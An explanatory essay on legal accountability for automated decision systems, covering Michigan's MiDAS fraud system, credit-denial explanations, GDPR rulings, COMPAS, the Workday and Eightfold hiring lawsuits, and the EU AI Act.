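In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency launched a system in which most of these stages failed. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, compared benefit claims with employers' wage records and decided whether claimants had committed fraud. It used fixed rules called logic trees and no machine learning.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), described how MiDAS handled discrepancies. The system sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic messages had 10 days to reply, and people who used paper had 14. If they missed the deadline, MiDAS recorded that they had deliberately deceived the agency, although it had no means of assessing intent. Certain answers had the same result, even when the claimant also denied intending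 to give false information.

It then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of two to four times as much. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the people who sued, faced a demand for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. If a claimant didn't appeal within 30 days and didn't pay, MiDAS started intercepting their tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of their wages.

Many of the discrepancies were not real. In another opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained that the system averaged a worker's income over a whole quarter. Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, loses her job, and truthfully reports no income for the other eight weeks of the quarter. The system divides her $6,500 by 13 and treats her as having earned $500 in every week she claimed. If the agency then counts eight weekly benefits of $300 as overpaid, she owes $2,400 plus,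 at the top rate, a $9,600 penalty. The consulting firm CSG had recommended averaging only when the employer didn't respond and the claimant gave no credible figures.

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state reviewed some of them and found that 93% of those accusations were wrong, Michigan Public reported in *State review* (2016). The agency admitted falsely accusing about 20,000 people while the system ran without human backup, according to Government Technology.

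Cases with some human involvement had a lower but still very high error rate. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of about 28,000 such cases and overturned 47.5% of them, according to the State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Averaged wages accounted for 72% of the reversals. Staff who decided cases used the same logic trees as the software, so they were likely to repeat its mistakes. The agency later said about 40,000 people had been wrongly accused, as Michigan Public reported in *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023).

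### Why the errors lasted

Of the missing steps, effective notice before a finding of fraud would have done the most to keep these errors from causing lasting harm. The agency used MiDAS to judge claims from as far back as 2007, so many messages went to online accounts and addresses that people no longer used. Teddy Broe, for example, had stopped checking his account when his benefits ended. He didn't appeal in time, and the agency took his tax refunds in May 2015 before clearing him that November.

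People who did see the questionnaire often couldn't tell what they had to answer. CSG had recommended adding the amounts at stake and making clear that people had to reply. The agency's new form did neither, and it also dropped the facts behind the accusation. The later notices explained why the agency thought it had overpaid someone, but not why it thought the person had lied.

Appeals worked much better than notice for people who got that far. Judges upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). This is good evidence that a hearing could correct the mistakes and that the main difficulty was getting one. It does not show that the system as a whole had a 92% error rate, as Open Minds claims, because innocent people are more likely to appeal.

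Even a prompt appeal didn't always protect people's money. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes how the agency billed Grant Bauserman $19,910 in December 2014. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015, before resolving his protest. It cleared him at the end of September and returned the money. The backlog of unemployment appeals had peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). A rule against collecting money during an appeal would have made the delay much less harmful.

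The state had a partial defence. In 2023 a federal appeals court found in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* that the four remaining plaintiffs had all been sent notices, with a right to appeal, months or years before they lost any money. Cahoo admitted deleting emails from the agency. The court held that two agency supervisors were immune from the claims because no clearly established law had forbidden what they did, and it didn't decide whether the forms were constitutional. A designer should measure replies to notices rather than the number sent. The agency could have done this, and a low count should have stopped it from treating silence as proof of guilt.

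The agency stopped making fraud findings automatically in August 2015, but compensation took far longer. A judge gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024, with payments due by the end of March, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). More than 3,000 people were due to receive a share, Bridge Michigan reported, which works out at less than $6,700 each on average. Most of those accused got nothing from the settlement, partly because the state's Supreme Court had limited the case to people whose money the agency first took on or after 9 March 2015, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022).

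### What a US lender must tell a refused borrower

US lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant it has refused. It must also give the specific main reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. "You did not reach our minimum score" isn't specific enough. The official commentary on the regulation suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. It also lets a lender write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short, so a legal notice can still be confusing.

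If the lender relied on a credit report, another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), requires it to name the credit bureau. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes, which the bureau normally has 30 days to investigate. Together these laws provide most of what MiDAS lacked. Their weak point is that a lender doesn't have to reopen the application once the bureau has corrected the file, so the applicant usually has to apply again.

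### One refusal, two top reasons

With a traditional scorecard, which adds up points for each answer, a lender can find the principal reasons by checking where the applicant lost the most points relative to other applicants. The commentary allows comparison with either all applicants or those who only just passed, and the two comparisons can produce different reasons. In a complex model, the effect of one input depends on the others, so no answer has a fixed number of points to compare.

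Suppose a lender refuses anyone with an estimated default risk above 18%. An applicant has high card balances, a missed payment and a short credit history. The model would give these risks to people with different combinations of the three problems:

| | Long history | Short history |
|---|---|---|
| Neither other problem | 4% | 9% |
| High card balances only | 16% | 21% |
| Missed payment only | 14% | 19% |
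| Both | 17% | 22% |

The applicant's risk is 22%, so the lender refuses her. One way to find the main reason for the refusal is to fix one problem at a time and rerun the model. A longer credit history would cut her risk by five percentage points, lower balances by three and a clean payment record by one, so by this method the main reason is her short credit history.

Many lenders instead use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The lender starts with someone who has none of the problems, adds them one by one in every possible order, and averages the increase from each. High balances add 12 points if they come before the missed payment and 3 if they come after it, an average of 7.5. The missed payment adds 10 points if it comes before the high balances and 1 if it comes after them, an average of 5.5. The short history always adds 5.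 The three averages sum to 18, the gap between 4% and 22%. The top reason is now her card balances.

Both calculations are correct, but if the applicant reads the Shapley version and pays off her cards, her risk falls only to 19% and the lender refuses her again. The one-at-a-time version ranks the missed payment last. If the missed payment was recorded by mistake, she may never find out. A lender can test a draft notice by changing the listed inputs and rerunning the model, and can add to the notice a combination of changes that would have led to approval. For this applicant, lower balances and a corrected payment record would together reduce the risk to 9%.

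### When a European score counts as a decision

European law gives people a stronger right to an explanation, but in fewer cases. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

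A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its methods in broad terms, withheld the inputs and weights as trade secrets, and argued that only the lender had made a decision. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023) held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not find out how her score was calculated, because the lender doesn't know and the bureau would have no duty to tell her.

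The CJEU's "draws strongly" test closes a loophole that New York City left open by letting employers decide for themselves whether their recruiters rely on a score. It also means that override rates could become legal evidence. But the court set no numerical threshold, so a bureau whose low scores lead to refusal 70% of the time can't be sure whether the test covers it.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU ruled on what the company has to explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. When she asked why, the credit company gave her information that suggested her credit was very good. The court held that she was entitled to a plain-language explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step satisfies this. The court suggested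 that it might be enough to explain how much different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to the one-at-a-time test above.

A company that claims a trade secret has to show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. This is a sensible compromise because an expert can check whether the explanation is true, which an applicant usually can't do. It is also slow. An Austrian court ruled in the woman's favour in October 2019, and more than five years later she was still trying to enforce the ruling.

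A US borrower gets less detail, but she gets it within weeks, whether or not a person made the decision. The European right may also shrink. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, and AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers, warns that the changes would move away from the general ban on automated decisions. In June 2026 the Commission and the member states' governments still differed substantially, according to Noerr's *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*.

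### Secret scores and simple models

Criminal defendants have more at stake than borrowers, but US courts have let judges use scores that nobody will fully explain to the defendant. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included high COMPAS scores, which the judge mentioned when refusing probation and sending him to prison for six years. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the accuracy of the scores because the developer kept its method secret.

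In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled against Loomis, who had challenged the use of risk scores in his sentencing. It reasoned that he could check his questionnaire answers and the public records behind the scores, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. The court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required sentencing reports to include warnings, including that the method is secret and that some studies have questioned whether the scores treat minority defendants fairly. These warnings don't enable a judge to tell whether a particular defendant's score is wrong.

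Checking the inputs is also less useful than the court assumed. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler described in 2017 how Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, was refused parole after a high COMPAS score. He found a mistake in one of the answers behind the score. But without knowing how the answers were weighted, he couldn't show how much the mistake had affected his score or persuade anyone to correct it.

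The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid the problem by using models that people can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation of a complex model can't be completely faithful, because if it were, it could replace the model. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and that person can't tell. Her alternative for the Broward County data predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, and a defendant whose record wrongly lists an extra offence could see whether the error changed the prediction.

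Defenders of complex models reply that simple models can be unfair too. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2019), point out that a simple rule gives the same score to people who differ, so a strong applicant in a weak category can't stand out. They prove that, under their assumptions, there is a more complex rule that is both more accurate and better for the disadvantaged group. They assume that the developer knows how good each type of applicant is, but real lenders and courts have to estimate this from limited and biased data. Defenders also point out that investigators can rerun a complex model with altered inputs, but Rodríguez had no way to run COMPAS.

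For criminal justice, Rudin has the better case, because interpretable models lose little accuracy there. Her case is less clear for credit, since lenders have far more data, although her team reported that its interpretable model matched the best complex ones in a 2018 competition on home loan data. A lender or court could reasonably require a developer to build the best interpretable model it can, then show how many decisions a complex one would improve. An interpretable model can still be unjust. Rudin's example uses sex as an input and predicts arrests rather than crimes.

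### Job applicants' scores as consumer reports

US employers have no general duty to tell applicants why they were rejected. A lawsuit against Eightfold, whose software ranks applicants for large employers, could change that for some automated tools. Two applicants sued in January 2026, alleging that Eightfold secretly compiles dossiers and rates each person's "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5, according to the National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) reports their claims that the company gathers data from social media and other online sources and gives applicants no chance to correct mistakes. The National Law Review describes their complaint as one about secrecy, and unlike the plaintiffs suing Workday, they don't allege discrimination.

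The plaintiffs argue that these scores are consumer reports under the FCRA, the law that lets borrowers see and dispute their credit files. According to JD Supra's *Groundbreaking Lawsuit Tests Whether AI Hiring Tools Trigger FCRA Compliance*, the law covers companies that assemble or evaluate information about people's character, reputation or personal characteristics to supply reports to others. If the plaintiffs are right, an employer would have to give an applicant a copy of the report before rejecting her because of it.

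By April the case had moved from state to federal court in California, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). Eightfold asked the court to dismiss it that month. The company says that it makes software for employers' internal use, which analyses information applicants provide, and that it is not a consumer reporting agency (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*). *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that the question was still open in October.

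The case depends a lot on where the data come from. Eightfold looks like a supplier of office software if it only processes what applicants send to an employer, but much more like a credit bureau if it adds information from elsewhere and sells the resulting score. US courts normally assume that a complaint's factual claims are true when deciding whether to dismiss a case, which helps the plaintiffs for now.

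Winning would give applicants notice and access to their data, but disputing a score would still be difficult. An applicant can prove she has a degree that her file omits, but it is much less clear what would prove that her score of 2 out of 5 should have been a 4.

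## Assigning legal responsibility

Suppose an employer buys a screening tool, and a fault in it keeps a qualified applicant from getting an interview. The developer chose the training data but never saw her application. The employer switched the tool on and set the threshold but doesn't know how the model works. The applicant can't see the model or the settings, and may not know that the employer used software at all. If the law makes nobody pay for the mistake, neither company has much reason to spend money preventing it.

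One principle from the economics of law is that whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply should pay for it. Here, that often means both the developer and the deployer. The developer can test and retrain a model once for all its customers, but only the deployer can decide whether the model suits a particular use, where to set the threshold and how much time reviewers get.

### Duties before use and liability after harm

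A government can impose duties on companies, such as testing a system before anyone uses it, or make them liable to compensate people the system harms. The economist Steven Shavell set out the standard comparison in 1984. Liability works well if companies understand their risks better than regulators do, expect victims to sue, and can afford to pay. Duties work better where victims rarely sue or companies can't pay.

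The strongest argument for legal duties is that few rejected applicants can tell that they were harmed by faulty software. Suppose a faulty tool costs 10,000 people $2,000 each and 1% of them win compensation. The company pays $200,000 for $20 million of harm, so it has no financial reason to spend even $1 million on prevention. Compensation can also come late or not at all, as it did for the people Michigan falsely accused of fraud.

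The best argument for liability is that it depends on what happened to people, while a company can meet a duty without protecting anyone. Employers in New York City, for example, could satisfy the city's audit law with pooled figures that revealed little about their own hiring. Liability also lets developers choose the safeguard that works best, and it can apply to tools that legislators did not foresee. The most important US lawsuit about hiring software, for example, relies mainly on statutes from 1964, 1967 and 1990.

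### A software vendor as an employer's agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, brought that lawsuit in February 2023 against Workday, whose software employers use to collect and screen applications. Mobley says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through it since 2017 and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected Workday's argument that the laws on employers didn't cover a software vendor. The statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent, and Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting candidates. It doesn't matter whether the vendor performs that function with staff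 or with software.

Lin imagined a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers that buy the tool don't know this and have no intent to discriminate, so if the vendor couldn't be held liable, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. She contrasted this with an employer that sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker isn't an agent, because its product takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

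Many products fall between these examples. A recruiter who uses a general language model to screen résumés writes the criteria, as they would with a spreadsheet, but the model determines how they apply. The ruling doesn't settle whether the model's supplier would be an agent.

At this stage Lin had to assume that Mobley's factual claims were true. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, because a company can know that its tool has unequal effects without intending them. She let his disparate impact claims proceed. To win on those, he has to show a significant disparity, identify a practice, and show that the practice caused the disparity.

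A hundred rejections alone are weak evidence of that. According to the plaintiffs' figures in Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. Even with perfectly fair software, an applicant with a 2% chance of an offer each time would have a 13% chance of being rejected a hundred times in a row. Lin gave the rejections more weight because they came from many employers and industries, with Workday as the common factor.

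### A large case with little data

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 or over so that they could join the age claim. Workday had objected that employers use its tools differently and that applicants' qualifications vary. Lin replied that everyone in the group shared the central question of whether the recommendation system disadvantages people over 40 (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). The standard of proof was low because the order's only direct consequence was a notice to applicants.

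In March 2026, Lin ruled in the Workday case that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, HR Dive reported. She later refused to let Workday appeal that point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

On 22 June she also let claims under California's employment discrimination law go ahead, wherever the applicants live, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from California. The lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under this law a vendor is liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customer is liable.

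The June ruling also revived a disability claim by an applicant with asthma who had survived cancer. She alleges that hiring tools can infer illness from signs such as medical leave. Lin rejected a new claim of bias against Asian Americans, and a theory based on Workday's own hiring, because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add them.

No court has found that Workday's software discriminates, and the company calls the claims false. A spokesperson told HR Dive that Workday's tools "don't make hiring decisions in California or anywhere else", that customers keep full control of hiring, and that the technology considers only job qualifications.

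In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants in claims about race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those people. Workday also says that 112 of the employers in the plaintiffs' declarations had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 had not, yet applicants reported rejection or silence from both groups. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

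Workday's comparison is relevant because applicants harmed by the features should do worse at employers that use them. But people who join a case like this have mostly been rejected everywhere they applied, so their accounts can't show whether success rates differ. A better test would compare older and younger applicants at the same employers, before and after each employer turned the feature on.

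The plaintiffs lack the data for that test. According to Workday, their expert didn't analyse age because the records they had obtained don't contain it. In May 2026 Laurel Beeler, a magistrate judge, refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant records. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that Workday's contracts give it no right to obtain those records on demand. The plaintiffs had also subpoenaed employers, some of which told them to ask Workday. A contract between two companies can therefore make it very hard for an applicant to prove a claim against either.

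### Design requirements in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act relies on duties before use. It treats most software for hiring and for scoring individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, along with many tools for police and courts. Its main requirements for these systems can be read as a design specification:

| Requirement | What the developer must do | What the deployer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and rights, reduce them, and test against measures chosen in advance | Follow the developer's instructions |
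| Data quality | Use relevant, sufficiently representative data and check for bias | Ensure that any input data it controls suit the purpose |
| Records | Document the design and build in automatic logs | Keep the logs for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Let a person understand, override and stop the system | Assign people with the competence and authority to do so |
| Accuracy | Achieve appropriate accuracy and state it in the instructions | Use the system only as instructed |
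| Monitoring | Collect evidence of performance throughout the system's life | Watch for risks, report them and suspend use if necessary |

Many of these duties address failures seen in earlier cases. With logs and a duty to monitor, the Dutch probation service might have found its swapped formulas sooner. Earnest's alleged failure to test individual inputs would be hard to reconcile with the rules on risk and data. The division of duties is also sensible, because each company is responsible for what it controls. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a screening tool can legally become the developer of a high-risk system and take on the developer's duties.

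The requirements are less demanding than the list suggests, because the Act sets no minimum accuracy or maximum gap between groups and lets the developer judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers of hiring and credit tools also assess their own compliance, without an outside certifier. Six months of logs won't cover OxRec's two-year predictions of reoffending, so a deployer that wants to check such predictions has to keep its records for longer. Regulators can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but only if they find a breach.

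Despite the Act, European applicants also have limited routes to compensation. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made it easier to prove that an AI system had caused harm. New product liability rules, due to apply from 9 December 2026, cover software, but only for harms such as injury, damaged property and lost data. Someone who is refused a job or a loan has to rely on discrimination and data protection law.

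### Sixteen more months

The high-risk duties for hiring, lending and criminal justice were due to start on 2 August 2026 but will now start on 2 December 2027. When the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, it said that the technical standards meant to help companies comply were late and that many member states had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the rules. Without a standard, a developer can't be sure what makes data "sufficiently representative", and two national regulators might give different answers.

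Critics objected that companies had known about the duties since 2024, and that the delay rewards those that did nothing. The delay also has a lasting effect, because the Act generally doesn't apply to high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A hiring tool first sold in 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline.

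The Commission's argument is reasonable for duties that depend on technical measures, such as accuracy, but much weaker for logging, because a developer doesn't need a European standard to store each applicant's inputs and score. If the EU had kept the original date for logs and documentation, regulators would have had more than a year of evidence by the time the other duties began.

### US law in December 2026

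US federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing the rules that gave companies a reason to look for disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give this enforcement low priority. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reported that the EEOC had backed Mobley's case. The EEOC then stopped pursuing disparate impact complaints, and it now plans to rescind its guidelines on selection procedures. In 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from Regulation B.

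Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and agencies can't repeal statutes, so applicants can still sue employers without the EEOC's support. Borrowers are in a weaker position because the credit statute doesn't explicitly mention disparate impact and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the statute covers it. Mortgage borrowers can also sue under the Fair Housing Act, which the Court ruled in 2015 allows disparate impact claims. Disparate treatment remains illegal in both employment and credit.

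State governments can also enforce their own laws, as Massachusetts did against Earnest three months after Trump's order. California has gone furthest on hiring. Regulations in force since October 2025 apply its employment discrimination law to automated decision systems. They also require employers to keep records related to these systems for four years, and make evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant in lawsuits. Separate privacy rules require many businesses, from January 2027, to notify people before software makes significant decisions about them and, with exceptions, to let them opt out. These privacy rules cover only software that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement, so a business may be able to avoid them by adding a reviewer, much as employers can under New York City's law.

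Colorado has moved away from imposing legal duties on design. Its 2024 law would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to carry out impact assessments. In May 2026, before that law took effect, the state replaced it with a narrower one that starts on 1 January 2027. Developers must give deployers information about a system's uses and limits. Deployers must tell people that they use the system, explain unfavourable decisions, and offer a way to correct data and ask for human review. The new law addresses many of the failures in Michigan's fraud system, but it relies mostly on existing discrimination law for finding disparities between groups.

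*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Applicants still have to prove discrimination.

Liability is weakest in criminal justice. US judges are immune from damages for their rulings, and other officials are often immune too, as two supervisors were in the Michigan case. Lawsuits can still change practice. Detroit's stricter rule on face recognition came from its settlement with Robert Williams. But a defendant wrongly detained because of a risk score has little chance of compensation, so duties that apply before a tool is used matter more for courts than for employers.

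### Does liability reward testing?

A company that tests its tool may find a problem in time to fix it, but it also creates a document that a plaintiff could use. The Workday plaintiffs asked for the company's bias tests, including the data, code and results. Beeler denied the request, ruling that attorney-client privilege covered the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Lin upheld the ruling in June 2026.

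The plaintiffs argued that the privilege protects conversations with lawyers but not facts, and that Workday had waived it by advertising its testing in a public fact sheet. Beeler held that the lawyers' selection of data could reveal their thinking, and that mentioning the tests outside court didn't waive the privilege. Workday can therefore tell the public that it rigorously tests its products "to confirm our tools do not harm protected groups" while withholding the results from people who say the tools harmed them.

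The argument for keeping test results secret is that companies may otherwise avoid testing. Suppose a vendor thinks there is a 30% chance that its tool has an unlawful gap. Testing costs $100,000 and fixing a gap costs $400,000. If the vendor leaves a gap in place, future applicants have a 10% chance of winning $10 million. If plaintiffs could see the test results, past applicants would win an extra $1 million on average whenever there was a gap.

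| Vendor's choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Don't test | 30% × 10% × $10 million = $300,000 |
| Test and fix, with private results | $100,000 + 30% × $400,000 = $220,000 |
| Test and fix, with results open to plaintiffs | $220,000 + 30% × $1 million = $520,000 |

The vendor saves money by testing only if the results stay private. If future applicants had a 20% chance of winning instead of 10%, not testing would cost $600,000, and the vendor would test whether or not the results were private. The figures are invented, but they show why access to applicants' records matters. Those records exist whether or not the company runs a bias test, so opening them to plaintiffs makes not testing more expensive without penalizing the company for testing. Beeler's ruling protected Workday's tests, but it also kept plaintiffs from getting its customers' records through Workday, which weakens the incentive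 to test.

Privilege could also keep bias test results from the engineers best placed to fix the model, as already happens at some lenders. Workday restricted its results to people who needed them for legal advice. Favro, in *AI Governance*, advises other companies that want the same protection to share results only with lawyers and the technical experts working under them.

A company loses the protection if it relies on its tests in court. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a defence firm's guide to the ruling, therefore recommends keeping confidential tests separate from those done for regulators. A vendor that follows this advice could test in private, fix any problems it finds and then commission a public audit, which would benefit applicants. It could also use the private test to find the customers or time period with the best figures and publish only those figures.

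Other rules increase the legal risk of not testing. California's regulations let a plaintiff point to missing or outdated bias tests. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) warns that an agency or plaintiff may be able to treat an employer's failure to keep data on adverse impact as evidence of that impact. This inference comes from the federal guidelines the EEOC plans to rescind, so employers may soon face less pressure to keep such data. Compulsory audits also produce evidence that a company can't easily keep secret. Gafni's *Why the May 29 Workday Ruling Should Change How HR Teams Pick* (2026) reports that Workday claimed no privilege over an outside audit done for New York City's law.

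US credit law offers a better approach. Regulation B keeps the results of a lender's voluntary self-test from being used against it, but only if the lender takes appropriate action to correct any likely violation it finds. This protection covers only tests that create new information, such as sending trained people to pose as borrowers, and not statistical analysis of the lender's own loan files. A legislature could extend it to bias tests of hiring and credit models, while requiring deployers to keep every applicant's inputs, score and outcome and to produce them when a court asks. Companies could then test their models without creating evidence against themselves, as long as they acted on any problems they found.
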